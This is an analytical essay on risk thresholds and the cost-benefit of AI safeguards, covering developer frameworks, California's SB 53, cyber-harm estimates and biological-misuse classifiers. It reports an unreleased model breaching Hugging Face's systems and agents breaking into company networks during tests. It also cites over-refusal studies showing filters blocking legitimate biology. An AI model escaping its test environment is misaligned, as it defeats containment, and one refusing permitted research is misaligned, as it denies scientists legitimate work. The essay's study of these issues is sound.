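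| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Safeguards during development as well |

"Uplift" means the extra help attackers get compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind's wording is therefore close to a risk threshold, except that it gives no figure for "severe". OpenAI's thresholds depend only on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. This might happen if the model could automate attacks but defenders used similar tools to repair flaws just as quickly.

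Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" to flag models that may soon reach the main level. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the main level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but if the model is still far from the main level and the risk is acceptable, the company may raise the alert threshold instead.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described dangerous cyber abilities but left the exact threshold undecided, and the company dropped the category in February 2026. Anthropic still restricts the use of Claude for cyber attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), it has three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks at each level. In a test on ten simulated attack challenges, with five attempts at each, a model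 refused all 50 attempts at the first prompt under the ordinary blocks and completed 34 under the blocks set for professional attack testers.

A developer can have strong safeguards without a threshold, but outsiders then can't check whether it has kept to its own rule. Two releases in April 2026 show the difference. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards and a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same hacking test, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

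OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August the company was rewriting its framework, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage of development and release. With a review at every stage, it matters less exactly when a model crosses a risk threshold.

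### What if other developers do less?

Developers increasingly judge a safeguard by how much it would reduce risk given what their competitors do. Google DeepMind considers whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because its own release then adds less risk. This is a reasonable use of the action threshold formula. Suppose a filter would stop 80 percent of the harm from a model, but nine in ten of the attackers it stops would do the same damage with a competitor's model. The filter then removes only 8 percent of the harm, and its action threshold rises from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 800.

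But every developer can make the same calculation. If the risk is 1 in 2,000, each may correctly conclude that its own filter isn't worth the burden, even though filters on all the models together would remove 80 percent of the harm and be well worth it. In that case, only an agreement or a law would get developers to install them.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would determine the pace of development. Anthropic still promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even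 if its own contribution to the total is small. This matters because a developer that compared itself only with its competitors could report a small added risk every year while the total risk became intolerable.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

A law could solve the coordination problem by setting one threshold for everyone. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, define catastrophic risk but don't set the level of risk at which safeguards are required. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident.

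At the US value of about $13 million per statistical life, 50 deaths are equivalent to $650 million, so the two parts of the definition are roughly consistent. But both parts measure severity, not probability, so the definition doesn't settle whether a developer has to guard against a 1 in 100 chance of such an incident or a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and removes 80 percent of the risk of a $1 billion incident. Its action threshold is 1 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 1 in 800 a year. If the incident would do $100 billion of damage, the threshold is 1 in 80,000 a year. Both incidents are catastrophic under the definition, which sets no upper limit on damage. Unlike the definition, HSE's guideline for accidents that kill 50 or more people includes a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year.

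In practice, California lets developers choose the level of risk at which they must use safeguards. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 penalises a company for failing to follow its own safety framework, not for missing a common standard. A developer must therefore do what its framework says, but it has fewer obligations if it commits to less there.

Developers also keep the legal definition of "catastrophic risk" separate from their own. Anthropic uses the term for much larger harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would meet the definition in California's SB 53, but might fall far short of what Anthropic's main policy is meant to prevent. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate document, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code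 of practice.

### Expected harm from cyber attacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, is an attempt to give different developers' thresholds a common measure. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm in a year as

number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They do this once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it, and the difference is the harm that the model adds. They then multiply this difference by a number that reflects how widely the developer releases the model. The number is 1 for public access through an online service and less than 1 for restricted access. It can be more than 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

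Suppose criminals attempt one type of fraud a million times a year, 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds, and each success costs the victim $10,000. Without AI, the harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts by 10 percent and the success rate to 1.2 in 1,000, the harm rises to $13.2 million, so AI adds $3.2 million. Restricting access to a small group with a multiplier of 0.05 would cut the added harm to $160,000.

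Anterola and colleagues start their calculation from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report a crime, and the FBI's figure isn't global.

The evidence about the models' ability comes from a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Earlier models, including two released in February 2026, never finished the attack. GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

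The paper concludes that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime, a rise of roughly 14 percent. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public access would give them. Of the forms of release considered, only use inside the company was clearly below $1 billion. Access for verified customers might also be below that level if independent audits showed that the checks worked.

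The paper states that many of these inputs are assumptions, including how the $500 billion is divided, how much AI would increase attacks, and all the multipliers for different forms of release. Its firmest conclusion is that public access would add more than $1 billion. The result scales with the estimate of total cybercrime, so even at the lowest estimate of $100 billion, public access would add $13.6 billion. The assumed effect of AI would then have to be almost 14 times too large to reverse the conclusion. That margin would be comfortable if the effect had been measured, but it is less so because the effect is a guess.

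The calculation also leaves out what AI does for defenders. The paper tests the effect of this omission by assuming that defensive AI prevents some of the added harm from phishing, email fraud and common malicious software, which makes up $49.65 billion of the total. Preventing three quarters of that harm would reduce the total to $30.7 billion, and preventing all of it would reduce the total to $18.25 billion. AI already helps defenders substantially. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026, though nobody has shown how much damage attackers would have done through those flaws.

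A more basic problem with the comparison to $1 billion is that SB 53 applies that figure to one incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. A thousand frauds of $1 million each and a 1 in 100 chance of a $100 billion disaster both come to $1 billion of expected harm, but they call for different safeguards. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference point. Their total is useful for judging whether public access to such a model adds a lot of harm, but much less informative about the rare, severe attack that the law is meant to prevent.

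### A threshold of one success

As a common minimum standard, Anterola and colleagues propose that stronger safeguards should apply once a model's rate of completing the 32-step attack is distinguishable from zero. To avoid relying on one lucky result, they require the lower end of the rate's confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they name, the Clopper–Pearson interval, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. After 1 success in 10 attempts, for example, the lower end is about 0.25 percent. One lucky result can therefore still trigger the stronger safeguards.

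That rule could be sensible if the safeguards impose little burden, because a false alarm then does little harm. Missing a dangerous model is the greater worry. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has a 60 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. The paper lists earlier models that failed all ten attempts as having a success rate below 5 percent, but ten failures rule out only rates above about 26 percent. Testers would need about 60 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a model with a 5 percent success rate succeed at least once.

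The result also depends on how much computing the testers allow. Increasing the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces into which models divide text) improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A well-funded attacker might succeed with a model that failed every official test, so the proposal fixes the computing budget in advance.

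Anterola and colleagues write that their threshold would stand even if their estimates of harm changed, because it marks the point where models first completed the attack. This makes the threshold easier to defend, but it differs slightly from what Koessler and colleagues recommended. The first success marks a change in what models can do, but nothing in the calculation shows that the risk becomes unacceptable there rather than somewhat earlier or later.

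### Why biology has no number yet

The same paper applies its method to biological weapons and concludes that the evidence is too limited for a numerical threshold. It divides an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring a biological agent, modifying it, preparing it, releasing it and avoiding detection. An attacker must complete every necessary stage, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each one.

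AI models mostly help with stages that require information. Suppose a novice has a 50 percent chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1 percent chance of completing the practical work. A model that made the planning certain to succeed would only double the overall chance of success, from 0.5 to 1 percent. If it also helped with the practical work, the increase could be far larger. But existing tests mainly measure knowledge useful for planning and some of the laboratory work. No agreed test measures how much AI helps with preparing or releasing an agent.

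Some stages can also be completed in more than one way. If there are two independent ways to acquire an agent, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19 percent. A calculation that considered only one would underestimate the risk by almost half. Anterola and colleagues also didn't estimate how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die, so their model can't yet produce an expected number of casualties.

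All three developers nevertheless have biological thresholds, and the lower ones are similar. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cover models that could help people with little training make known weapons, and Google DeepMind's concerns attackers with low to medium resources. These thresholds aren't easy to apply. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes its lower threshold.

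### Safeguards before the evidence is complete

A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which it provisionally treated as past the lower chemical and biological threshold. Anthropic says the protections include filters on dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users and measures against theft of the model's weights.

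OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the agent was rated High a month after OpenAI warned about biological weapons. OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High for biology that year, though it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

Doctors do the same, for example, when a patient may have bacterial meningitis. They often give antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive, because the antibiotics do little harm and a delay can be fatal. In Pauker and Kassirer's terms, the probability of disease is high enough that doctors should treat the patient without waiting for a test.

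A developer can make the same kind of calculation. Suppose a model that has crossed the threshold would add $10 million of expected harm a year without safeguards, and a $400,000 filter would remove 80 percent of it. The filter is worth using if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above $400,000 / (0.8 × $10 million), or 5 percent. A developer that puts the chance at 30 percent should switch on the filter and continue testing. But if the only option were a one-year delay costing $6 million, the chance would have to be above 60 percent, even if the delay prevented all the harm. Acting on weak evidence is therefore easiest to justify when the safeguard imposes little burden and the developer can reverse it.

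Tests of AI models tend to miss abilities that others could bring out with more computing power or better tools. If a test misses many dangerous models, passing it is a poor reason to withhold a safeguard, just as a doctor shouldn't withhold antibiotics because of a negative result from an insensitive test.

The evidence can change quickly, as it did for Astra, a later OpenAI model. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen monitoring and containment, prompted partly by this preliminary evidence. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation before responding, it would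 have lost more than three weeks of protection while staff were already working with the model.

### Limits from nuclear power and aviation

Some writers want AI developers to meet numerical limits like those in older industries. Koessler and colleagues draw on other industries' experience with risk thresholds, and Price suggested the accident rate of commercial flights as a crude upper bound. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. For large aircraft, a catastrophic system failure must have a probability of about 1 in a billion or less per flight hour.

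These are tolerability limits, so they would help to decide whether to allow a model's release, not whether to add a safeguard.

The usual objection is that AI lacks the failure data that such limits are based on. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate of 1 in a billion per hour by testing whole aircraft would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers test the parts instead. If a catastrophe requires two independent parts to fail in the same hour, each part can fail up to once every 32,000 hours or so. Showing that takes about 95,000 hours per part without a failure, which 100 copies tested at once could complete in about 40 days.

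This shortcut depends on the parts failing independently. If one failure in a hundred disabled both parts, the chance of catastrophe would be about 1 in 3 million per hour, more than 300 times the limit. Aircraft engineers have decades of records to help them find causes that disable both parts. AI developers have far fewer records, and people deliberately try to defeat their safeguards. Two filters trained on similar examples may miss the same disguised request, and an attacker who finds one such request can use it repeatedly. Each new model may also have abilities that earlier models lacked, so a good record for an old model is weak evidence about a new one.

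The objection is strongest against extremely low limits and doesn't rule out all numerical targets. Anterola and colleagues offer their figure of 1.5 percent of public access as a target for auditors to check. If it meant simply that no more than 1.5 percent of attempted attacks get past the safeguards, auditors would need about 200 independent attempts, all blocked, to show that a developer had met it. Anthropic's 50 blocked attempts are too few, especially since they came from only ten challenges, but a developer could easily run a test several times larger.

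## Is a filter against biological misuse worth its cost?

A test like that can show that a safeguard blocks most attempts at misuse. Whether the safeguard is worth using also depends on how much harm those attempts would have done and how much trouble it causes everyone else. Researchers have published figures on both for one AI safeguard, a filter that screens conversations for help with biological weapons.

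Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company builds them. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it allows help with school chemistry but not with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many harmless and harmful examples, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. In the 2025 design, one classifier reads each request and another reads the answer as the model produces it, and either can stop the conversation.

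### Extra computing and false refusals

Sharma and colleagues' first prototype filter refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which would have made the model almost useless. They then built a better version to block help with chemical weapons. It added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. A filter built with the same methods to cover biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons together refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. The widely quoted 0.38 is therefore probably too low for a biological filter of that generation.

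*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Anthropic ran it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05 percent of requests. It requires about 1 percent more computing, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| Filter | Extra computing | Refusals per million requests |
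|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 2025 | 23.7% | 3,800 |
| All four kinds of weapon, 2025 | Not given | 17,400 |
| Successor, 2026 | About 1% | 500 |

Nearly all requests are harmless, so these figures are also roughly the number of false refusals per million harmless requests. The successor's figure could be slightly too high, because some of the requests it flagged may have been dangerous.

Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent of traffic. But Cunningham and colleagues also measured an older-style filter themselves, and it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. The new design refuses about a third less traffic than that filter and needs only 3.5 percent as much computing.

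### Who bears the false refusals?

A filter that wrongly refuses only 500 harmless requests per million can still block a large share of those on one subject, because the refusals don't fall evenly. Suppose 1 harmless request in 1,000 concerns dangerous viruses or toxins, and all the false refusals fall on those requests. The filter then blocks half of them, and people asking about other subjects are unaffected.

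Some biologists do face refusal rates that high. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of AI model and supporting software on 61 tasks from published research, such as designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The combinations refused between 7 and 74 percent of the tasks. Most refusals came from the developers' filters rather than the models. With GPT-5.5, for instance, the filter blocked 40 percent of the tasks and the model declined another 4 percent.

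The team also wrote 46 tasks that hid a real hazard in an attached file, and nearly every combination refused fewer of these than of the legitimate tasks. The filters seem to react more to alarming words than to dangerous biology. The study overstates the burden on a typical biologist, because the team, half of whom work for two biotechnology companies, chose legitimate tasks that sound risky. The team doesn't claim that an ideal system would accept all of them.

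A model that refuses more requests does not necessarily detect more of the risky ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 141 protein-design requests to 19 models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. It scored how well each model separated riskier requests from harmless ones, using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a quantity that also appears in the formula for the value of a medical test. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in overall refusals.

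*BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on genetic sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 percent of the toxin sequences and 38 percent of the harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 percent and 7 percent. The difference on toxins could be due to chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is too large for that. Sonnet 5 therefore wrongly refused almost six times as many harmless sequences for little or no extra detection. *BioTIER* (2026), which covers 52 models, also found that a model can refuse more in high-risk areas without refusing more biology in general. All these tests count the models' own refusals together with any from filters, so they show how large the burden on biologists can be but not how much of it Anthropic's classifiers cause.

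The burden also grows when a model carries out a long project by itself, because one refusal can stop the whole project. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1 percent chance of a false refusal, 18 percent of such projects will fail.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

Estimates of the filter's benefit have to rely on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, under several conditions. The experts' median answers were:

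| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards lower the estimated risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent a year. That reduction of 0.85 percentage points means 850 fewer expected deaths a year if each epidemic kills 100,000. Subtracting 0.4 from 1.5 to get 1.1 points, or 1,100 deaths, would be wrong because those two answers assume different things about AI.

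Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. By the experts' figures, this should have raised the risk for 2028 to 1.5 percent, unless the test is a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory with AI's help.

### The trial with novices

A randomised trial has since directly measured the help that a filter is meant to prevent. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus. Half had only the internet, and the others also had leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off.

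Of the participants with AI, 4 of 77 (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) without it. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

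There were signs of a modest benefit from AI. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models have improved since mid-2025, and people may have become better at using them.

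Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median prediction was that 27 percent of the AI group would succeed. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40 percent. After learning the true figure, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said they would put the chance at about 0.7 percent if a future trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 percent.

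The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models were far from enabling half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The figure of 850 is therefore a forecast of the deaths that safeguards would prevent if AI became much more useful to novices than it was then.

### The filter's share

At the US value of about $13 million per statistical life, preventing 850 deaths is worth about $11 billion a year. Nobody has published the total burden of filtering, so the spending and request figures here are invented. Suppose developers spend $50 billion a year running leading models, which answer a trillion requests. At the 2026 rates, the filter would add $500 million in computing costs and wrongly refuse 500 million requests.

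Most people who get a false refusal rephrase the question or give up, which costs them perhaps 10 cents each. If 2 percent of the refusals interrupt a researcher and cost $45 each, false refusals cost about $500 million in total, and researchers bear nine tenths of that. This would bring the total burden to $1 billion a year.

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people does $1.3 trillion of harm at the same value of life. The filter is worth its burden if it lowers the annual chance of such an epidemic by more than 1 in 1,300, or 0.077 percentage points. In the forecast, the safeguards together lower that chance by 0.85 points, so the filter is worth using if it accounts for more than 9 percent of the reduction.

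The 2025 chemical filter's rates would reverse this result. At those rates, computing would cost $11.9 billion, and false refusals, at the same average cost, would add $3.8 billion. The total exceeds the safeguards' whole benefit, so that filter would not have been worth using on all traffic, however well it worked. The improvement in these rates affects the result more than any plausible change in the detection rate would.

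The cost of false refusals is the less certain part of the burden. If they average $5 each instead of $1, the total burden is $3 billion and the filter's share has to be at least 27 percent. Some of the blocked work might also have saved lives. A filter that prevents 200 expected deaths from epidemics but delays vaccines and treatments enough to cause 200 other deaths is not worth using, even if it costs nothing to run.

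### How much of the reduction comes from the filter?

The forecast of 0.4 percent is for three measures combined: developers keep their models' weights private, they protect the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A filter is only part of the second measure, and the forecasters did not say how much each measure contributed.

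A simple model can reproduce their answer. AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk of 0.3 percent. Suppose weights are private, so nobody can remove the filter, and the filter and DNA screening each stop 70 percent of the added risk that reaches them. Together they leave 9 percent of the added risk, so the total risk is 0.39 percent, close to the forecast of 0.4. Whichever safeguard is adopted first removes 0.67 points, and the other removes 0.2. If DNA screening is already in place, the filter prevents 200 expected deaths a year, worth $2.6 billion.

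The 70 percent is an assumption. In automated tests, a model with the 2025 filter refused over 95 percent of attempts to extract forbidden help, compared with 14 percent without it. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the 2026 version and found one serious weakness. But a determined person can keep trying, so blocking 95 percent of attempts might remove much less than 95 percent of the risk.

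Making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues suppose that an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the attacker needs ten detailed answers, the chance of getting them all is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent. That would be a large reduction, but the figure holds only if the steps are independent and the attacker can't find the missing answers elsewhere.

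### Would the result survive other assumptions?

The $2.6 billion figure is uncertain for three more reasons. AI may not become as helpful to novices as the forecast assumes. Some attackers may use a model with no filter, and more will do so if developers publish the weights of equally capable models. And the experts may be wrong about the risk by a factor of ten or more.

The calculation also has an error in the opposite direction, because it counts each epidemic as killing exactly 100,000 people when the survey asked about epidemics that kill *more than* 100,000. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The table applies these changes cumulatively.

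| Change | Expected deaths the filter prevents a year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening is already in place | 200 | $2.6 billion |
| AI has only a 50% chance of becoming that helpful | 100 | $1.3 billion |
| Half of the attackers can use an equally good unfiltered model | 50 | $0.65 billion |
| An epidemic kills 2.5 million instead of 100,000 | 1,250 | $16 billion |
| The experts overstate the risk tenfold | 125 | $1.6 billion |

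The filter's benefit falls below its burden of $1 billion only in the third row. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, two moderate doubts are enough to make the filter not worthwhile. If it would kill 2.5 million, the filter is still worthwhile after allowing for both doubts and a tenfold error by the experts, but not a hundredfold error. The answer therefore depends more on how many people such an epidemic would kill than on how well the filter works.

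Righetti estimates the risk with a separate model, which multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would try, and the chances that they would avoid being stopped and start an epidemic. He concludes that if AI enabled a further 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus such as influenza, and also helped with planning an attack, the annual risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. Expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year. A filter with a burden of $1 billion would then need to prevent less than 1 percent of the added deaths to be worth using.

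Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower figures, a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and about 6,000 additional deaths. But Righetti's agreement with the survey is less reassuring than it looks, because his 90 percent range for the higher risk runs from 0.15 to 13 percent and the two studies rely on similar kinds of judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop, points out that nobody has been able to check such estimates against real outcomes, and that groups of experts disagree.

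The forecasters' accuracy in predicting the trial's results provides a limited check on their risk estimates. The most accurate forecasters gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18 percent before the results and 0.10 percent after. Both figures are about half those for the whole group, a much smaller correction than tenfold. However, the middle half of all 77 forecasters' original answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, so the mean, on which expected harm depends, is probably well above the median of 0.3 percent.

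Whether developers should release a model that could help novices make a virus is a separate question. On the survey's figures, the annual risk with all the safeguards in place is still 0.1 percentage points above the baseline. That means an extra 100 expected deaths a year if an epidemic kills 100,000 people, or 2,500 if it kills 2.5 million. A regulator might find that risk intolerable and still agree that any model already in use should have the filter.

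### Expensive checks on a few requests

A safeguard that is too expensive to use everywhere can be cheap if developers use it only where the danger is. Suppose a very thorough check makes an action cost 100 times as much. If 1 action in 1,000 gets the check, the average cost per action is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099

so the whole system costs about 10 percent more. Checking every action would make it cost 100 times as much.

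The 2026 filter needs little extra computing because it runs its larger classifier on only a small share of exchanges. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal calculations, checks every exchange and adds almost no computing. In the December run, it passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the larger classifier. If the larger classifier needs 20 percent as much computing as the answer itself, running it on every exchange would add 20 percent, but running it on 5.5 percent adds only 1.1 percent.

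The arrangement also reduces false refusals. The probe can forward anything slightly suspicious, because a false alarm at that stage uses a little extra computing instead of interrupting a user. The final stage blocks only about 1 in 110 of the exchanges that the probe forwards.

The weakness of this design is that no later check can catch what the first one misses. If the probe sends 95 percent of dangerous exchanges to the larger classifier, which recognises 90 percent of them, the system stops 85.5 percent. If a check costs 100 times as much as an average action and is run on 0.1 percent of actions, none of them dangerous, it adds 10 percent to the total cost and prevents nothing. The first check should therefore be as sensitive as the budget for the second allows.

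Human review can be affordable if people review only appealed refusals. Reviewing a trillion requests at $5 each would cost $5 trillion. In the earlier example, however, only 10 million false refusals interrupt researchers, at a total cost of $450 million. If researchers appealed all of them and quick reviews spared them 80 percent of that cost, developers would spend $50 million on those reviews to save researchers $360 million. Attackers would also appeal, so reviewers would need enough expertise not to be fooled.

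Developers could also exempt researchers whose identity and employer they have checked. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a service for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard as a public chatbot. On Righetti's central estimates, people with doctorates in laboratory biology account for a tenth or less of the risk that AI adds, mainly because there are only about 150,000 of them.

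Suppose the exemption removes the whole $450 million burden on researchers and gives up a tenth of the filter's benefit. If the filter prevents $2.6 billion of harm a year, the exemption loses $260 million of that benefit and is worthwhile if checking identities costs less than $190 million. But if epidemics kill 2.5 million people, the filter prevents $65 billion of harm, and the exemption loses $6.5 billion to save $450 million. Developers should then keep the filter on for researchers too, and spend the money on reviewing their appeals quickly.

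## Which cheap safeguards suit rare failures of AI systems themselves?

Filters against biological weapons guard against deliberate misuse, but AI systems can also fail when nobody is trying to misuse them. A chatbot can give dangerous advice to someone who asks for help in good faith. An agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, can break into a real company's computers during a test. Researchers have measured how often chatbots give harmful advice, but the data on agents breaking out of tests is little more than a count of incidents. Anthropic also lets its models leave abusive conversations to spare the models distress, although nobody knows whether they can feel any.

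### Screening a chatbot's advice

The UK AI Security Institute has measured harmful advice in live conversations (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). In its trial, 2,302 people in Britain each talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most about their health, career or relationships, and a control group about hobbies. A smaller AI model checked every reply before the participant saw it, and if it classed a reply as harmful, GPT-4o had to write another.

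The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09 percent of all GPT-4o replies were potentially harmful. Without the screening, 22 of the 2,302 people, or 0.96 percent, would have seen at least one. The risk per person is about ten times the risk per reply because each conversation contained many replies. The number needed to treat is about 105, meaning the classifier screened replies to about 105 people for each person it kept from seeing a potentially harmful one.

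Suppose screening one conversation costs 5 pence in computing and delay. Sparing one person a potentially harmful reply then costs about £5.25, so screening is worthwhile if such a reply does more than £5.25 of damage on average. This is plausible, because about three quarters of the people who received personal advice said they had followed it, and more than 60 percent said so even when the stakes were high. If only 1 such reply in 1,000 led to an injury costing £10,000, the average damage would be £10.

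The figure of 22 could be too low, because the researchers reviewed only replies that the classifier flagged and could not count the harmful ones it missed. The classifier was 96 percent accurate on test examples, but half of those were harmful, and the researchers left out borderline cases and the ones their experts disagreed on most. If it wrongly flagged 4 percent of safe replies in the trial, it would have raised about 44 false alarms for each harmful reply it caught. The true ratio was probably much lower, since the paper reports few flags. False alarms did little damage in this trial, because the participant only had to wait a few seconds for a different reply. A filter that refused to answer would need to be far more precise.

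The trial also tested an even cheaper safeguard. Some participants talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to follow best practice and refer people to experts where necessary. The instructions made no detectable difference to the number of harmful replies. There were so few harmful replies that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, but the result doesn't justify using the instructions in place of the classifier.

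### People in crisis

We can learn little about people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis from a single conversation with a member of the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 800 million people use ChatGPT in a week, those percentages amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

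These figures measure distress among users, and the chatbot fails only if it responds badly. OpenAI retrained its model with advice from clinicians, made it easier to reach crisis helplines, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It estimates that unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm then fell by 65 percent in real use, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. If 10 percent of the 1.2 million people had been getting an unsatisfactory reply each week, a 65 percent reduction would spare 78,000 of them, compared with 780 if the rate had been 0.1 percent.

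OpenAI does give absolute figures for a test of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which the share of satisfactory replies rose from 77 to 91 percent. But it warns that error rates in such tests don't represent ordinary use. The lack of a rate for ordinary use may not matter much for retraining, because sparing even 780 people a week would justify an update that imposed almost no burden on everyone else.

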